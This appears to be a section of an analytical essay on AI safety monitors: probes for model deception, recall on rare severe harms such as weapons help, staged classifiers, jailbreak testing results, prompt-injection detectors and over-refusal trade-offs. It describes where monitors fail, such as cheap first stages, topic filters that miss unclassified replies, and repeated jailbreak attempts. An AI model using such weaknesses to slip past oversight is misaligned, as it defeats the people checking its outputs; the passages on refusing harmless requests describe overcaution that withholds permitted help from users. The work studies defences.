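The specialized probes should also be tested as a group against the general probe, at the same total false positive rate, because false alarms from separate probes add up. Natarajan and colleagues recommend considering such combinations but didn't test one.

Repeating the comparison with larger probes, models and datasets would show whether the specialists' advantage disappears with scale, and so whether a developer needs several probes. It would not show whether different types of deception share a signal. To test that, researchers could train the general probe on every type except one and see whether it detects the missing type. If it caught partial truths after training only on outright lies, the two would share a signal, but if it caught them only after training on examples, the general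 probe would be several detectors in one.

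## Detecting the rarest and most severe failures

Comparing one general lie detector with several specialised ones takes hundreds of labelled examples of each type of deception. Real examples of the most severe failures, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are very scarce. Developers have to test monitors for these failures on a few real cases or on artificial ones, then run them on traffic where nearly every alarm is false.

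### How a rare category disappears from a score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 violations in 15 categories, and ten of the violations involve help with weapons. If a monitor goes from catching all ten to catching none, its pooled recall falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A developer who compares versions by pooled recall would prefer the version that misses all ten if it also caught 11 more insults.

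The average recall across the 15 categories would fall by 100/15 = 6.7 points, which is hard to overlook. But the average would fall just as much if recall dropped by 6.7 points in every category, so it doesn't show where the problem is. Developers need the recall for weapons by itself, which here would be calculated from ten cases.

### What a few test cases can show

A monitor that catches every violation in a small test may still miss a substantial share of violations in general. If it misses a share m of all violations, the chance that it catches every one of n independent test cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. By the usual standard, a tester rules out any miss rate that would give a perfect result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the miss rate of roughly 3/n.

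| Test cases, none missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This assumes the cases are independent. Sixty rewordings of six questions provide far less evidence than sixty separate cases, because a monitor that detects one version of a question will often detect the others.

The uncertainty in a detector's measured accuracy can differ greatly between classes. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a model with about 0.5 billion parameters, trained to label the documents an assistant retrieves for a user as safe, suspicious or malicious. On the test set, it correctly labelled 99.4% of the 311 malicious documents (95% confidence interval 97.7% to 99.8%) but only one of the six suspicious ones (3% to 56%). Labelling all six correctly would have raised its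 overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The suspicious class is rare in this data, but it contains borderline documents rather than the most dangerous ones. The detector misclassified five of these documents. It labelled four of them malicious, which would still have set off an alarm.

Part of the shortage came from how Rai cleaned the data. One language model wrote and labelled the examples, another labelled them again, and Rai kept only those on which the two models agreed. Suspicious documents made up 3.8% of the original examples but 0.9% of the final test set, partly because the models disagreed about them more often. GuardZoo sent such disputes to human annotators, which costs more but keeps the difficult cases.

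Developers can also write artificial examples of rare violations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 uses such examples in its cybersecurity tests, which measure how often the model itself follows the company's policy. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, compliance rose from 97.3% to 97.5% on the artificial examples but fell from 96.4% to 92.8% on difficult examples from real use. Artificial examples can make a measurement more precise without making it representative, and the same could happen in a test of a monitor.

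### One violation in a million messages

Suppose one message in a million is a severe violation, a monitor has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and a second check reviews every alarm, keeping 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. The table shows what would happen to a billion messages.

| | Violations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.095% |
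| With the second check | 855 of 1,000 | 10,000 | 7.9% |

About one in a thousand of the first monitor's alarms is real. The second check raises this to about one in 13, but lowers recall from 95% to 85.5%. It also can't recover the 50 violations the first monitor missed.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.95/0.001 = 950 for the monitor and 0.90/0.01 = 90 for the second check. The final odds are

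(1 / 1,000,000) × 950 × 90 = 0.0855

which corresponds to a probability of 7.9%. The 90% and 1% must be rates for messages that the monitor has already flagged. A second check might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary messages but 20% of the harmless ones that confused the monitor. Precision would then be 0.4%, so a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first is of little use.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only withholds a reply, the monitor alone wrongly blocks about one harmless message in a thousand, and nobody has to investigate. Banning people based on alarms that are wrong 92% of the time would be much harder to justify. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a graduated response, in which the system blocks the reply, triggers an automated review and escalates to a person when needed.

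A monitor's recall per message also differs from its chance of stopping a determined person. With 95% recall and independent errors, someone who tries 20 versions of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. But OpenAI argues in its system card for GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. Under the same assumptions, if someone needed ten replies and had one try at each, the chance that all ten got through would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

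Neither calculation is realistic, because errors aren't independent. A method that gets one request through will often work for the next, so testers pay particular attention to universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the person making them.

### Anthropic's monitors for weapons

Anthropic runs dedicated monitors for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company gets enough training data for such a rare kind of harm. Its staff write down which content is forbidden and which is allowed, and language models use this "constitution" to generate examples of both. If a new threat appears, the staff can change the constitution and generate new data.

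A separate classifier can be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Their study of cheap monitors covered only biological weapons. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 prompts and compared them with versions that reuse the guarded model's own computation. The costs below are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real figures secret.

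| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

They then used the cheap monitors to decide which prompts a classifier as large as the guarded model should read. The cost of such a system is

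cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. With the probe in front and f = 5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. The best combinations cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing accuracy. Some even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage screened out prompts that would have caused false alarms.

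These accuracy comparisons cover false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Even at 0.1%, only one alarm in a thousand would be real, given the base rate above. Nobody had yet attacked these monitors directly, and a first stage that uses little compute may be easier to fool.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that did face direct attacks. A probe scores Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the verdict. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to Haiku, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

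The paper compares this system with three earlier designs. People tried to defeat each one, and the third column shows how many of their methods got harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Successful methods per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
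| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the original system. The improvement is much smaller when measured against the previous-generation version in the paper's own table, which refused 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

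The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is thin, because testers found one successful method in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. However, they spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a method that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

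The paper also tested a similar probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information from a model. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of ordinary conversations were refused, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The probe's recall may be lower than 98.6%, since an attempt can also fail because the model's answer is too vague to be harmful.

Since very little real traffic is harmful, the refusal rate of 0.05% should be close to the false positive rate. But those refusals aren't spread evenly across users, because the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. If 1% of traffic concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were in that 1%, the system would refuse 5% of those requests.

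### OpenAI's staged monitoring

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first passes messages about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity to a larger safety reasoner. The reasoner identifies which part of a detailed list of threats, if any, the reply falls under, and blocks the reply if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the activations of the model writing the reply. These can pause the reply partway through while another system checks whether it is harmful.

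A subject filter should be less sensitive to wording than a filter for harmful intent, because a politely worded question about toxins is still about toxins. But it also passes on students' biology homework, so the second stage has more to review.

The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with their biology safeguards switched on.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
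|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

These rates are for the model and its monitors together, so they don't give the monitors' own recall. Answers that didn't really address the question also count as refusals. Astra's safeguards stop about half of the harmful requests that Sol's let through, but they refuse nearly five times as many harmless ones. Without results at other thresholds, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better detection and how much from a greater tendency to refuse.

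An earlier test gives some evidence about the monitor itself. OpenAI reports that when expert testers got GPT-5.5 to give dangerous biological help despite its training, the safety reasoner identified the high-priority cases. This is encouraging because Karne had found that monitors are weakest on exactly the requests that a model is willing to answer, but it doesn't measure recall.

### Dedicated monitors against general ones

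These results show that a dedicated monitor can use little compute and be hard to defeat, but they don't show that it catches more of the severe violations than a general monitor would. None of the studies compares dedicated and general monitors of the same size on a severe category at the same false positive rate.

Two other studies come close. RouteGuard's experts beat general models in some domains, but the comparison used F1 scores without fixing the false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues compared their cyber-misuse probe with a language model under the same limit on false positives, but the two differed greatly in size and in their inputs.

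Rai compared detectors that are all fairly small. The table gives their results on the same set of documents.

| Detector | Built for | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai's detector | Prompt injection | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Prompt injection | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard | Prompt injection | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | General safety | 43.7% | 45.9% |
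| Rai's base model, without training | No specific task | 11.6% | 5.9% |

Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance, although it has about twice as many parameters as Rai's detector. But Meta didn't train it to recognise prompt injection, whereas Rai's detector was tested on examples written by the same language model that wrote its training examples. A narrow purpose is evidently not enough to make a detector good, since Prompt-Guard is also a dedicated detector and it flagged more than two thirds of the harmless documents.

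Rai's detector also had the advantage of receiving the user's question, while the others received only the retrieved document. This explains little of the gap, because the detector still had 98.7% recall and a 3.8% false positive rate when Rai hid the question. The training data probably matters most.

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same base model, one on only the severe category and the other on many categories, and set both to the same false positive rate on the same harmless traffic. Researchers would need about 430 severe cases per monitor to reliably distinguish 90% recall from 95%, or somewhat fewer if they tested both monitors on the same cases. GuardZoo has 70 single-label conversations about child abuse.

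### Severe categories aren't always the hardest

General guards may already be fairly good at detecting the most severe categories of violation. In Poly-Guard, Kang and colleagues tested how well five guard models detected violations of the EU AI Act in text altered to evade them. The guards did better on the eight categories that correspond to practices the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, than on less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. WildGuard missed 31.5% of the altered violations overall but almost none in the prohibited categories.

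Kang and colleagues suggest that severe categories have clearer meanings, and that developers do less to make guards robust on less severe ones. Either explanation would weaken the case for a separate monitor, since a general guard would already perform best on severe categories.

The result is limited evidence about rare failures. The test included only violations that all five guards had caught before the alterations, so it measures only whether a guard still catches them afterwards. Language models wrote the examples, so even severe categories could have plenty of them. The test also defines severity by legal class, and subliminal manipulation is a very different harm from a nerve agent.

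OpenAI's tests of its models' own refusals in biology follow the same pattern. OpenAI separates severe requests from dual-use ones, which seek information that has legitimate as well as dangerous uses. Astra handled 99.8% of the severe requests safely and 97.0% of the dual-use ones, and the two models before it also did about three percentage points better on the severe requests. Ambiguous requests are harder to recognise as dangerous than a blatant request for a weapon, and a developer with few examples of a category can't easily tell how well a monitor handles the ambiguous ones.

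### Failures nobody foresaw

A dedicated monitor can also make a system worse at noticing anything outside its purpose. Rai tried the prompt-injection detector on 300 documents from PoisonedRAG, a public test. The documents contain invented facts meant to make an assistant give wrong answers, but none of the hidden instructions the detector had learned to look for. The detector caught two of the 300, or 0.7%, while the same model without the specialised training caught 14.3%.

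Rai considers this outside the detector's purpose, not a failure. That's fair, and the untrained model's 14.3% detection rate is also too low to protect anyone. Some of its detections may be luck, since it flagged 5.9% of harmless documents in the main test. But an operator who replaced a general monitor with this detector would lose the general monitor's limited ability to detect unfamiliar threats.

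Anthropic's method of changing the constitution and generating new examples shortens the time between identifying a threat and detecting it, but it can't help until someone has identified the threat. Topic filters have a similar gap, because a dangerous reply never reaches the safety reasoner if the first stage assigns it to neither biology nor cybersecurity.

OpenAI also runs a broader monitor on Astra's work as an agent. It reads the model's reasoning and actions and looks for anything outside the user's instructions, such as deleting files or sending out private data without permission. It can pause or end the conversation. Because it compares actions with the user's instructions rather than with a list of dangerous subjects, it might detect a new kind of failure. However, it runs alongside the agent, so some harm can happen before it intervenes, and OpenAI warns that it may miss misaligned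 behaviour.

A developer can use a general monitor and a dedicated one together. Adding a dedicated monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% to a general one with a rate of 1% raises the combined rate to at most 1.05%. If the dedicated monitor is a probe followed by a classifier that rarely runs, it also adds little computation. The main burden is collecting the data, testing the monitor and keeping it up to date, so developers are likely to build one only for the few harms they consider catastrophic.

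### Weighting failures by severity

A score can give severe failures more influence without a separate monitor. Let n be the number of violations of each kind in the test, r the monitor's recall on them, and w the harm done by missing one. The severity-weighted recall is

(w₁n₁r₁ + w₂n₂r₂ + …) / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

In the test with ten weapons cases and 9,990 ordinary violations, Monitor A catches 95% of the ordinary violations but only two of the weapons cases. Monitor B catches 85% of the ordinary violations and nine of the weapons cases. An ordinary violation has a weight of 1.

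| Weight of a weapons case | Monitor A | Monitor B | Effect of one weapons case on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 85.0% | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 88.2% | 85.5% | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 57.5% | 87.5% | 5.0 points |
| 10,000 | 26.8% | 89.5% | 9.1 points |

A large weight makes the weapons cases count, but the score then depends mostly on them. At a weight of 10,000, the 9,990 ordinary violations account for only 9% of the score, and one lucky detection of a weapons case can raise it by nine points. Severity weighting therefore doesn't solve the small-sample problem, and a tester who uses it should publish the number of severe cases and a margin of error.

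People can often choose between two monitors without agreeing on exactly how much weight to give a severe failure. Monitor A catches 999 more ordinary violations and Monitor B catches seven more weapons cases, so B is better if missing a weapons case is more than about 143 times (999/7) as bad as missing an ordinary violation. Someone who would set the weight at 1,000 and someone who would set it at 1,000,000 can agree on B. If weapons cases are rarer in real traffic than in the test, the break-even weight is proportionally higher.

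The same reasoning applies to Astra's biology safeguards. They stopped 16.7 more of every 100 harmful requests than Sol's did, but also refused 3.7 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one such request in 10,000 is harmful, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 2,200 times as bad as a needless refusal. That seems likely when a miss could lead to an epidemic, but not when it would only reveal facts that are in any textbook.

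At present, developers mostly make these judgements themselves. OpenAI writes the list of threats that its safety reasoner applies, and Anthropic writes the constitution. OpenAI does consult outsiders. It invited 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to a two-day workshop on threats that more capable models might pose. But its own leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, acting on the recommendation of an internal advisory group.

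A developer's incentives differ from the public's because it loses customers when its monitor refuses harmless requests, while most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people. Left to itself, it may give severe misses too little weight. A legislature has a better claim to set priorities for everyone, but legal classes such as those in the EU AI Act are coarse and don't specify how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one disaster.

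The right balance can also depend on the user. OpenAI gives vetted biology organisations more permissive settings and applies stricter ones to accounts it considers risky. A needless refusal does more harm to a vaccine laboratory than to a curious stranger, and the laboratory's requests are less likely to be malicious. Both differences favour a higher threshold for the laboratory. But someone still has to decide which users to trust, and anyone who stole a trusted laboratory's account would get the permissive settings too.
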